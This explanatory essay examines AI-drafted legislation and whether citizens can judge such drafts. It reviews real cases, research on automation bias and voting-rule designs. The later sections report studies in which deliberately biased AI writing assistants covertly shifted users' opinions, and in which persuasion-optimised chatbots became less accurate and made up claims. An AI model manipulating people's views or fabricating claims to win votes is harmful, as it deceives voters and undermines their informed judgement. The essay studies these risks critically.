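Officials would approve these rules knowing how staff had written them. Members of the public can comment on a proposed rule but can't vote on it. Their main protection is the courts, since a judge can strike down a rule if the department did not follow the required procedure or reason its way to the decision. A department that can't explain why a safety limit is 40 and not 50, because Gemini supplied the number, would struggle to defend the limit in court. In July, Newhouse (2026) reported in *AI's growing role in rulemaking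 raises new transparency questions* that such worries were growing.

### Virginia and the United Arab Emirates

Other governments want AI to recommend changes to existing laws. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that the software scans regulations and guidance for text the state could streamline, and that the aim was to cut regulation by a third. Vulcan's product can also write new rules, but the order, as McQue describes it, was about finding old ones to trim.

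Such a list still gives the software agenda-setting power. Suppose the bus town has 300 transport rules and asks an AI which ones to drop. If the AI lists 100, officials will probably argue about those 100 and never look at the other 200, some of which may be worse. A target of one third also biases the software toward cutting rules, much like the drafter in the economists' models who always wants more spending.

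The United Arab Emirates announced a broader plan in April 2025. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to link the country's laws to court rulings and public services and use AI to suggest amendments continuously. The government had yet to build the system, but expected it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

In the United Arab Emirates, the rulers and cabinet decide on federal law. The Federal National Council, which is partly appointed and partly elected by a limited group of voters, advises them. If AI drafts a law under this plan, the people who approve it do not depend on a general election to keep their posts, whereas Porto Alegre residents who disliked Rosário's experiment could vote against him.

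### Tools that help without drafting the law

Most parliaments that use AI give it smaller jobs. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes several. Italy's Senate groups similar amendments together and flags those that may be meant only to cause delay. Its Chamber of Deputies has backed a tool that summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies sorts legislative material with a program called Ulysses, and is adding a chatbot. In New Zealand, the office that writes the country's laws tested AI on first drafts of explanatory notes, which explain in plainer language what each clause does.

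Even these jobs can affect a decision. A busy legislator may read the note and skip the clause, just as a resident of the bus town may read the leaflet and skip the budget. If the Italian software groups together two amendments that differ in one important word, staff may treat them as duplicates.

Monique Priestley, a state representative in Vermont, told McQue that she had used a language model to research how other states protect the data they hold. The results drew her attention to a Californian law. She contacted a digital rights organisation about it and then introduced a bill based on it. She chose the law herself and checked her work with other people, but she might have chosen a different law if another state had come up first.

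In Estonia, by contrast, a member of the public used AI to build a tool that looks for mistakes in bills, and it flagged an error that people had written and parliament had missed. The error was letting online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to consider using such tools. A similar program might help voters in the bus town more than the official leaflet, provided that whoever drafted the budget did not also supply the program.

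The table compares the cases, beginning with those where AI wrote most of the text.

| Case | What the AI did | Status | Who approves | Did they know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre ordinance | Wrote all eight articles; staff revised them | In force since November 2023 | City council and mayor | No |
| Lieu's resolution | Generated the text | Introduced in 2023 | US House of Representatives | Yes |
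| Finegold's bill | Wrote much of the first draft | Filed in 2023 | Massachusetts legislature | Yes |
| Kazakh children's bill | Helped write over 120 amendments; its share is unknown | Under government review | Parliament | Yes |
| US transport rules | Would write most of each document | A plan, with one reported draft | Department officials, after White House review | Yes |
| Virginia's regulations | Finds text to streamline | Ordered in July 2025 | State officials | Yes |
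| Emirati laws | Would suggest amendments | Announced in April 2025 | Rulers and cabinet | Yes |
| Italian, Brazilian and New Zealand tools | Sort, summarise, check or explain | In use or in trials | Legislators | Presumably |

### An Italian platform where users vote

In all of these cases, officials or legislators make the final decision. The closest thing to an approval vote by ordinary people is an experiment on Le Primarie delle Idee ("the primaries of ideas"), an Italian website launched in April 2026 where users write policy proposals and support those they like. Galasso and colleagues registered the experiment in June (*Prompting Democracy*, 2026).

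From 25 June to 20 September, they randomly steered users towards one of two ways of writing a proposal. Some got AIdea, an AI assistant that helps users turn a concern into a concrete proposal through conversation. Others filled in a template on their own. The assistant came in two versions, one that follows a fixed sequence of steps and one that allows open-ended conversation. They separately randomized whether users saw labels showing which proposals AI had helped to write. Each user stayed in one of the eight resulting combinations throughout.

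The labels make it possible to test Rosário's guess. If users who see them give AI-assisted proposals fewer supports and comments than users who don't, then knowing about the AI reduces support for a proposal. The quality of the proposals can't explain the difference, because both groups see the same ones. In Porto Alegre, all the councillors voted without knowing about the AI, so this comparison isn't possible.

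The researchers will also test whether AI makes proposals better. Three language models will answer twelve yes-or-no questions about each proposal's complexity, clarity and appeal to voters, and the majority answer will count. Language models may give higher grades to the kind of prose that language models write, which could partly explain a high score for the AI-assisted proposals. The website itself ranks proposals by what users do. It gives three points for each user's support, two for joining an event about the proposal and one for a comment, so three angry comments would seem to count as much as one supporter.

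Users could also ignore the route they had been given, so the main analysis compares everyone steered towards the assistant with everyone steered away from it, whatever they did afterwards. This keeps the groups comparable but makes the effect of AI look smaller than it is. Galasso and colleagues calculated that they would need about 614 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a small difference. When they last updated the registration, in mid-October 2026, they did not yet know how many people had taken part and had posted no results.

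The final vote ran from 2 to 6 October. Users could rank up to three of twelve broad policy themes, but did not vote on the wording of proposals. Some eligible users first received a recommendation presented as coming from AI. It named a theme picked at random, either from those they had already been active in or from the rest. If users then ranked that theme higher, it would suggest that people follow an AI's voting advice even when it is random. A drafting system that also explained its drafts would then have considerable influence over the approval vote.

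The design does not oblige a government to adopt the winning themes. Users were volunteers on a political website, who probably care more about policy than most voters do. The collective dialogues of Konya and colleagues also ended in a non-binding vote, but those voters did see the actual clauses.

### Citizens' ideas in Brazil's Senate

Brazil's Senate lets citizens propose laws but keeps the decision for itself. *From Citizen to Senator* (Noveck, Dias De Queiroz and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone can submit an idea for a law online or by telephone. If the idea gathers 20,000 signatures within four months, a committee considers whether to turn it into a bill. Citizens have submitted more than 120,000 ideas and signed them over 11 million times. Their input has influenced 46 bills, but none of their ideas has become law as written.

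One reason is that an idea can be only 140 characters long, so senators and their staff currently have to add the definitions, deadlines and exceptions. Rosário's instruction to ChatGPT was 289 characters, about twice that limit, and ChatGPT turned it into eight articles. If the Senate gave citizens a similar tool, they could submit complete bills. But 20,000 people might then sign a bill because of its first sentence, and support an exception in article six that neither they nor the bill's sponsor had thought about.

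Noveck and colleagues suggest more modest uses, such as finding duplicates of an idea before they split its support. Citizens sent 69,000 questions to committee hearings in 2024, and the Senate's staff already use AI to pick out the most relevant ones.

### How much the officials' experience carries over

None of these cases combines AI drafting with a binding vote by citizens alone. In Porto Alegre, 36 councillors held the binding vote on the AI's draft. Users of the Italian website could vote on AI-assisted proposals, but the result was not binding.

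Some of what happened to officials would probably happen to citizens too. ChatGPT filled the gaps in a short instruction with policies of its own, and it would do the same whoever voted afterwards. The drafting office caught the unfinished sentence, which anyone who read that far could see, but left the undefined word "adequate" in place. Residents of the bus town could expect similar help from a town lawyer, who would check that the budget was in proper form but might not ask whether it was what they wanted.

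The power to amend makes a larger difference. Kazakh deputies can strike out the identity cards and keep the filters, while citizens in an approval vote would have to accept or reject both. Experience with officials may therefore make AI drafting look safer than it would be in a referendum. On the other hand, a referendum on children's identity cards would attract newspapers, campaigners and opponents who would check every clause for problems, whereas Porto Alegre's bill about water meters drew no such scrutiny.

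Councillors also have more reason than voters to trust a text. They know the colleague who proposed it, can ask him about it, and may need his vote next month. In Porto Alegre this trust probably helped the bill pass, since its sponsor had signed a justification he hadn't written. Residents who receive a budget from a drafting system have no such colleague. They might read it more suspiciously, or they might assume that someone at the town hall has already checked it.

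## Can citizens judge a draft they did not write?

Every design in which AI drafts and citizens approve assumes that checking a proposal is easier than producing one. Buterin compares this to sudoku. Solving a puzzle can take an hour, but anyone can fully check a finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once.

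Parts of a bus budget work the same way. If the draft promises a bus to the hospital at 7.15 every weekday, a resident can look for it in the timetable. The night nurse can find out in a minute whether the 11.40 still runs. People who already know what they want can usually tell whether a draft includes it.

Citizens are much less likely to notice what is missing. Suppose clause 9 reads, "Holders of a concession pass travel free on all scheduled services." This generous-looking clause would make disabled residents start paying for the town minibus they book by telephone. The old rule gave pass holders free travel on all *town* services, but the minibus has no timetable, so it isn't a scheduled service. To notice the change, a resident would need to know the old wording and remember the minibus, which clause 9 doesn't mention.

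*Micro-legislation* is a name for small changes like this one, a few words in a long text that serve a narrow interest and that hardly anyone else notices. A taxi firm that wanted the minibus's passengers might have suggested the word "scheduled" in its comment on the budget. The drafting system might also have copied the word from another town's rules without anyone intending the effect. The passengers lose their free travel in both cases.

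A complete check must also compare the draft with every other rule. If the budget has 40 clauses and the town has 300 transport rules, there are 12,000 pairs that might conflict. Costs in later years are even harder to see. A lease on electric buses that is cheap for two years and expensive for the next eight would look like a saving in this year's budget, and a resident could check every sum in that budget without finding a mistake.

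The town does have many readers, though. Suppose the two thousand residents who sent comments all read the draft, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting the problem with clause 9. If they read independently, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them spots it, far better than a single clerk with the same odds. But that reader has to tell the others before the vote, and they have to believe her. The people most likely to notice are the minibus's passengers, and there may be only a few dozen of them.

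### People checking machines

Long before language models existed, researchers found that people, including experts, often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called *automation bias*. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains that people may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or may follow its advice despite contrary evidence. In the bus town, residents might assume that the official leaflet would have mentioned any problem with the minibus.

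Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. Some only restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so an official can satisfy them by signing whatever the machine produces. Seven go further and call for "meaningful" oversight. They don't define it precisely, but they suggest that overseers must understand how the algorithm works, be able to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on it.

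Voters in the bus town can vote no, but Green's evidence suggests that this power may not help much. American judges can overrule algorithms that estimate how risky it is to release a defendant before trial, and they often do. But they tend to overrule recommendations to release people, which increases the number in jail, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

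Explanations don't reliably help either. In some of the experiments Green reviews, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when its advice was wrong, or when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. In one exception, staff who used a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

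*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* suggests how easily people defer to an AI. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI, which was biased, disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time. When it agreed, they almost never did. Participants had little at stake, however, and people may hold more firmly to a view about their own bus service.

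Most of Green's evidence also comes from settings unlike a referendum. Police officers and judges assess predictions about one person after another, while voters assess one text that will apply to them. Voters have more reason than a police officer to care about a mistake, but much less time and training to find it. An officer who stops the wrong man usually finds out the same day, but a voter who approves an expensive lease may move away before the price rises and never learn of the mistake.

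Green's second argument applies more directly to voters. He thinks ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it makes people comfortable with flawed algorithms and shifts the blame for errors to the front-line staff who were supposed to catch them. In the bus town, the blame would shift to the residents. A council that would never adopt an unchecked AI budget might be willing to put one to a vote, and if the minibus passengers complained in January, the council could point out that the town had approved clause 9.

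### Long ballots and short summaries

A voter's judgement also depends on how the ballot question is worded. Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish government proposed to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The UK's Electoral Commission tested the question on members of the public and advised dropping "Do you agree" because it could lead people towards a yes. The ballot paper then asked only whether Scotland should be an independent country. An AI system that drafted both the law and the ballot question could influence the vote through similar wording.

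Long ballots are also a problem, because many voters answer the questions at the top and skip some of those further down. An AI system can draft measures with little effort, so a town could easily ask residents to vote on fifty instead of five. The people still voting on the fiftieth may be retired, unusually patient or personally affected by it, and the median voter among them could want something quite different from the median voter in the town. A measure can then pass with a clear majority of the votes cast on it even though most residents have no opinion of it.

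The usual remedy is a summary. McQue reports that Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, uses language models to reduce long bills to a few clear sentences for her constituents and colleagues. These summaries could be an improvement, since a bill is no use to voters if nobody can follow it. In the same article, Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science, warned that policymakers may be "seduced" by the speed and polish of a model's answers, which tend not to show how uncertain the content is.

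Luettgau and colleagues (2026), cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reported that conversations with AI increase political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. This suggests that AI could help a resident learn how the town funds its buses. Understanding a particular draft is a different task, because there is little online about its individual clauses.

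Feeling that you have learned something isn't good evidence that you understand it. Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss political issues by text with humans or AI systems, and checked the factual claims in the messages. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. A summary of clause 9 that said "Pass holders will travel free" would be clearer than the clause and make residents more confident, but it would leave the minibus passengers worse informed than if they had read nothing.

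Developers can try to prevent such mistakes by instructing the model. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* takes this approach, using written constraints to limit false statements and political bias in the information voters receive. Even a small town could write its own instructions. But a model can follow an instruction to be neutral and still leave out the minibus, because nothing in the clause indicates that the minibus is relevant.

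A better test of a summary would be to ask readers how the draft would affect particular people. For example, a researcher could ask residents whether a wheelchair user who books the minibus would pay more under the new budget, and how sure they are of their answer. A summary that made residents more certain but no more accurate would make the approval vote worse.

### When AI helps write the comments

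AI may affect residents' opinions when they write their comments, before they judge the draft. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side. Everyone then answered a survey about social media, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts.

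The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used the assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph that agreed with it. If the bus town gave residents such an assistant, the two thousand comments could lean towards the morning hospital line before the drafting system had read any of them.

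Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues have since run two experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. As one group typed, an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured the tests, which they could add to the essay by pressing tab. A second group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a third had no help.

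People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who had no help. Opinions moved even among the 30 per cent or so who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the fixed list had a smaller effect than writing with the assistant, so exposure to new arguments doesn't fully explain the result.

In the second experiment the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote alone did not. Warning people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference, so a label on the town's assistant reading "may be biased" would probably not protect anyone.

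Most people did not notice the bias. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. They had read every suggestion closely enough to accept or reject it, which is more attention than most voters would give a budget.

*Reactive Writers* helps explain why this close reading doesn't protect them. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying the sessions in which they had written with an opinionated assistant, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after about two seconds without typing, often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then spent their effort deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of looking for their own ideas. Topics the assistant raised were more likely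 to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

The writers felt in full control because they could change anything. Residents with an approval vote can similarly reject anything, but they are reacting to somebody else's list of topics. A night nurse deciding whether she agrees with the hospital line may never mention the 11.40. Mor Naaman, who worked on all of these studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. A town could ask residents to do the same by collecting their comments before showing them a draft or offering an AI assistant.

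The researchers deliberately made their assistants biased, so the experiments don't show how much an ordinary one would shift opinions. They also measured opinions shortly after the writing, and the effect may fade. But Bhat and colleagues argue that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose which arguments and examples to offer. The drafting system in the bus town must make a similar choice when it decides what the budget is about.

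### Persuasion by chatbot

People can also talk to an AI about a measure before they vote. In 2024 Massachusetts voted on Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate certain psychedelic drugs. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked residents of the state to rate their support for the proposal from 0 to 100 and had them talk to a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Around 500 people took part, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, and Smithsonian magazine reports that their ratings changed by roughly 10 to 14 points on average.

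This was much larger than the effect of similar chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, which moved the other candidate's supporters by about two to four points. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, while many had probably never thought about regulating psychedelics. A bus budget is more like the psychedelics question, because most residents would have few firm opinions about it. In the candidate experiments, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

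The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence. In the Canadian version of the experiment, a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, increased the share of people who said they would vote for him by about 7 percentage points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts, the increase was about 2.5 points. Democratic theorists hope that voters will change their minds because of evidence, provided that the evidence is true.

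A companion study in *Science*, whose abstract Rand (2025) shared in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Special training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Rand, who worked on both studies, told *Scientific American* that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence starts making claims up.

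Hackenburg and colleagues then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 as an incentive to persuade.

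| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in percentage points | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

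The AI seems to be more persuasive than the debaters because it can deliver more information. It wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage disappeared and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

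Participants could hardly tell how much of what a persuader said was false. The correlation between the share of false claims and whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is probably the study's most worrying result for an approval vote, because a resident who can't tell which claims about a budget are false can't make up for a misleading explanation by reading it more carefully.

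### From conversations to ballot texts

None of these experiments tested people reading a ballot text on their own. Reading is probably less persuasive than a long conversation with an AI that answers every objection, although the evidence isn't entirely consistent. Summerfield and colleagues cite an early study in which messages written by GPT-3 increased support for a smoking ban and tighter gun control by only about 2 to 4 per cent on average. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages that used interaction to make people think were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

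*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people who think better of a message do not necessarily change their attitudes. If residents tell the town its leaflet is well written, the town still doesn't know whether the leaflet has influenced the vote.

The voting experiments exaggerate what an AI could do in a real campaign. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), and the study kept them talking. During a referendum, people would also hear from neighbours, newspapers and the other side. Some residents would refuse to talk to a chatbot about buses at all, let alone for 14 minutes.

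Persuasion also fades. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), about a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A law stays in force after the persuasion wears off, so if residents voted on the evening they talked to a chatbot, the town might get a budget that most of them would no longer support by the summer.

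The experiments match the bus town most closely if residents can ask the drafting system about the budget it wrote. This might well inform people, as many designers would expect, but in the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the instruction that made the AI persuasive was to provide information. A chatbot told to win votes for the budget and one told to explain it could produce much the same conversation, full of relevant facts about depreciation and passenger numbers. Residents would have to know the chatbot's instructions to tell which one they were talking to.

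### Panels, opponents and AI critics

Voters can get help from other voters who have had more time to study a measure. In 2010 Oregon introduced the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of about two dozen voters spends several days questioning the supporters and opponents of a ballot measure. The panel has no power over the measure, but it writes a one-page statement that the state prints in the pamphlet voters receive before the election.

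One of the first panels studied Measure 73, which set long minimum sentences for certain repeat offenders. Its members pointed out that the measure could send 15- to 17-year-olds to prison for at least 25 years, which voters could easily miss in a measure about dangerous adults. Of the 24 members, 21 opposed the measure, but voters passed it with about 57 per cent in favour. Some voters may not have read the panel's page, or may have read it and still wanted the longer sentences.

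A similar panel in the bus town could compare the draft with the old rules and ask the council who would lose money. It would be more likely to find the minibus if it had to hear from people who use each service. But if its members spent four days asking the drafter's chatbot questions, they would be exposed to the drafting system for longer than anyone else in town, and could end up the most persuaded by it. They would do better to question human experts and the draft's opponents, and to use a different AI system if they needed one.

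Some places print statements from both sides side by side. California's voter guide, for example, carries arguments for and against each measure, with rebuttals. If a group of minibus passengers got half a page in such a guide, they would need only one sentence about the word "scheduled". AI could help them write it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might let small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

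Equal space is important. The AI lost its lead over debaters when it had to write at human length and speed, so a strict word limit should remove at least some of the advantage of piling up claims. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test printed statements, where speed makes no difference to the reader. A word limit also doesn't prevent false claims, which readers seem bad at spotting on either side. Someone would have to check both statements, which a panel of citizens could do.

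A second AI system could look for problems that people miss. It can compare all 12,000 pairs of clauses and rules in an afternoon, which no panel could do. This approach has worked at least once, when the Estonian tool caught the casino tax error. Drexler would give AI critics a permanent role.

How much a critic adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the drafter. Suppose one AI reviewer finds 80 per cent of the hidden problems in a draft. Adding a second reviewer that also finds 80 per cent cuts the share missed from 20 per cent to 4 per cent if the two make unrelated mistakes, but a copy of the first that makes the same mistakes leaves it at 20 per cent. A copy of the drafting model is an especially poor critic, because the problems left in a finished draft are the ones the model didn't catch while writing it. Giving the copy different instructions, such as to look for groups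 who would lose something, might help a little.

Buying the critic from another company may not be enough, just as opinions on Habermolt were no more varied when users brought their own agents. Companies train their models on much of the same text, including the same old laws, and their models may share political leanings and blind spots. If every model treats "scheduled services" as a standard phrase, none of them will flag clause 9.

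A critic can also raise too many warnings. If it produces two hundred about a six-page budget and most concern commas, residents will stop reading before they reach the minibus. Its warnings can also be wrong, and a confidently worded false warning might lead residents to reject a good draft. Green's evidence about automation bias applies to the critic as much as to the drafter, since a resident who sees "no problems found" has even less reason to read the draft herself.

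The bus town could measure all of this before relying on any of it. Green argues that before a government adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its form of human oversight works, and that the public should then review and approve the case for using the algorithm. The town could take several old budgets, plant a known problem such as clause 9 in each, and give them to groups of residents. Some groups would have only the text, and others would also have a summary, a panel's statement, opposing arguments or an AI critic. The town could then count how many problems each group found and how many harmless clauses it objected to.

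## Which voting rules weaken the drafter?

Even residents who understood every clause of the bus budget could only accept or reject it. In the spending example, the median voter wants 50 and the default outcome is 20, so a lone drafter that wants as much spending as possible can pass a draft of 80 without misleading anyone. A town can change its voting rules to make that harder, but most changes give somebody else a new way to influence the result.

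### Rival drafts

One change is to let someone else write a rival draft. Residents choose between the drafts, then vote on whether they prefer the winner to the default. A rival draft of 55 beats 80 because everyone who wants to spend less than 67.5 prefers it, including the median voter. If the first drafter could reply, it might offer 46, the rival might answer with 53, and both drafts would end up close to 50. A drafter that expects competition therefore does better to start near 50.

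The order of proposals matters. If the drafting system has to publish first and can't revise, a rival who wants very little spending can answer a proposal of 80 with 21. The median voter, at 50, is 29 points from 21 and 30 points from 80, so 21 wins, and the town gets a budget almost as far from the median voter's preference as the one it rejected. Had the system published 52, the rival would have needed a figure between 48 and 52 to win.

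Competition also does little if the rivals aren't real opponents. Two drafters with the same sponsor might offer 80 and 78, which saves the town 2 points. The sponsor could also enter a decoy of 95 to make 80 look moderate. Two honest systems built on the same model might produce similar drafts without anyone planning it.

A town could instead choose the proposer by lot. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) study a series of majority votes in which a randomly chosen member makes each proposal and the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. If preferences are balanced around the median, the median voter's favourite wins after two rounds, whatever the default. For other distributions, two rounds are enough as long as either the default or the first proposer is not extreme.

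The bus scale shows why this could work. A resident who wants 70 could get it passed in the first round, but the next person drawn could then move the budget anywhere between 30 and 70. If she dislikes large misses from 70 much more than small ones, she may do better to propose 50, because nobody can move the budget from there. The resident drawn in each round could tell the town's drafting system what to write.

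The result applies to choices on a single scale, and it depends on everyone knowing how preferences are spread and on having the second round. With only one vote, a resident who wanted 80 could get it, just as a lone drafter could.

### Amendments from residents

Residents could also amend the draft before the final vote. On the single scale, any amendment closer to 50 beats the text it would replace, so one resident who proposes 52 can undo most of the drafter's advantage. In the Swiss canton of Glarus, where voters meet once a year to pass laws, any voter can propose a change, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Konstruktives Referendum* (2022).

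People can also use amendments to defeat a reasonable draft. Suppose the draft is 60 and the default is 20. In this town, 30 per cent of residents want less than 40, so they prefer the default to the draft, and another 25 per cent want more than 75. Someone proposes raising the draft to 90. The high spenders vote for the amendment because they like it, and the low spenders vote for it because they expect the amended draft to lose to the default. The amendment passes with 55 per cent. In the final vote, the median voter, who wants 50, is closer to 20 than to 90, so the default survives. The high spenders could prevent this by rejecting the amendment, if they recognised why the low spenders supported it.

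With several issues, majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did among the three districts, and whoever sets the order of votes then gains power. Legislatures usually vote on rival amendments in pairs, then put the winner against current law. Bochsler (2010), in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, points out that because current law enters last, it wins whenever there is a cycle, unless people vote tactically. A town that allowed amendments in order to weaken its drafter could therefore mostly strengthen current law.

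### A better default

On the spending scale, each point added to the default lowers the highest draft that can pass by one point. A default of 35, for example, would limit the drafter to 65.

Keeping current law as the default is the easiest rule to write, because nobody has to choose a new one. But current law may give the drafter its power, as Oregon's outdated limits on school spending did.

A town could require a tolerable fallback instead, such as the average budget of the last five years, adjusted for inflation. Somebody has to choose the formula, and a drafter can exploit a generous one too. If the fallback is 60, a drafter that favors high spending can propose a budget of 95 that residents will reject, leaving the town with 60. A comfortable fallback also removes the pressure to agree on changes the town urgently needs.

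Alternatively, the ballot could let residents send the draft back with an instruction, such as "spend less". Officials learn little from a plain no vote, and in Oregon they often responded to one by proposing the same budget again. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) explains that revision can weaken a drafter because voters who expect a better offer after a rejection have a reason to refuse the first one. The drafter is then competing with its own later proposals, which can eliminate its advantage. Under other conditions, the chance to revise helps the drafter, as it helped the uncertain drafter who could try 80 before falling back on 60.

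Revision is much riskier for voters if each approved draft becomes the new default and the same drafter may propose again. Ali and colleagues showed that under these rules, a fair default may protect residents only in the first vote when several issues are at stake. A town that lets residents send drafts back should therefore make each approval final for the year.

Sending a draft back takes time, and the budget year starts on a fixed date. The instructions can also contradict one another. One majority might ask for lower spending while another asks to keep both evening routes, and the drafting system would have to choose between them.

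### Splitting the package

Separate votes on each clause prevent bundling, so the drafter could no longer use the popular hospital line to pass the cut to evening buses. But they can also produce a budget that nobody wanted. Suppose the town can afford any two of three things, and residents vote as follows.

| Residents | Add the hospital line | Keep the evening buses | Keep the old fares |
|---|---|---|---|
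| One third | Yes | Yes | No |
| One third | Yes | No | Yes |
| One third | No | Yes | Yes |

All three measures pass by two to one. Every resident voted for an affordable budget, but the combined result is a budget that the town can't pay for and no one chose. Bochsler notes that the risk of such a result grows with every question added to the ballot. The town could instruct the drafting system to balance the budget after the vote, but the system would then make the hardest choice.

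A less drastic option is a *single-subject rule*, which requires each ballot measure to deal with one topic but doesn't split the measure up. Swiss law has such a rule for referendums, so a measure can't combine questions from unrelated policy fields. Bochsler adds that this makes cycles less likely, because they arise more easily when voters judge a mixed package. But the rule would not help with the hospital line and the evening buses, because both belong in a bus budget.

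Someone also has to decide what counts as one subject, and whoever decides can keep measures off the ballot. In Zurich, citizens could propose rival texts to the cantonal parliament's laws, but the parliament itself ruled on whether those texts were valid. *Das konstruktive Referendum* (Glaser, Serdült and Somer, 2016) describes a dispute over a tax law in which the parliament declared one rival text entirely invalid. Voters could consider the text only after Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court overturned that decision because striking out part of the text would have been enough. In the bus town, neither the council nor the drafting system should judge whether a rival budget is admissible.

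Giving an issue its own vote can affect other decisions. In a formal model in *Pandora's Ballot Box* (2022), a binding referendum gives the majority its preferred policy on that issue, but it can also change which party wins the next election. If the bus town decided the 11.40 by referendum, residents who had been choosing their councillor because of that bus might vote for someone else, and the town might get different policies on housing or schools.

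### The Swiss tie-break question

Swiss voters can approve two rival texts on the same ballot. When a citizens' initiative proposes a constitutional change, parliament can answer with a counter-proposal. Under the *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights*, the ballot then has three questions: whether the voter prefers the initiative to current law, whether the voter prefers the counter-proposal to current law, and which should take effect if both succeed. Officials count each question separately and ignore blank answers.

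The option to vote yes on both reforms is important. Until 1987, Bochsler explains, a voter could support only one of the initiative, the counter-proposal and current law. A reform needed an absolute majority, so two similar reforms would split their supporters and current law would survive. Parliament could therefore damage an initiative by offering a milder version of it, and sponsors often withdrew their text so that at least the milder version could pass.

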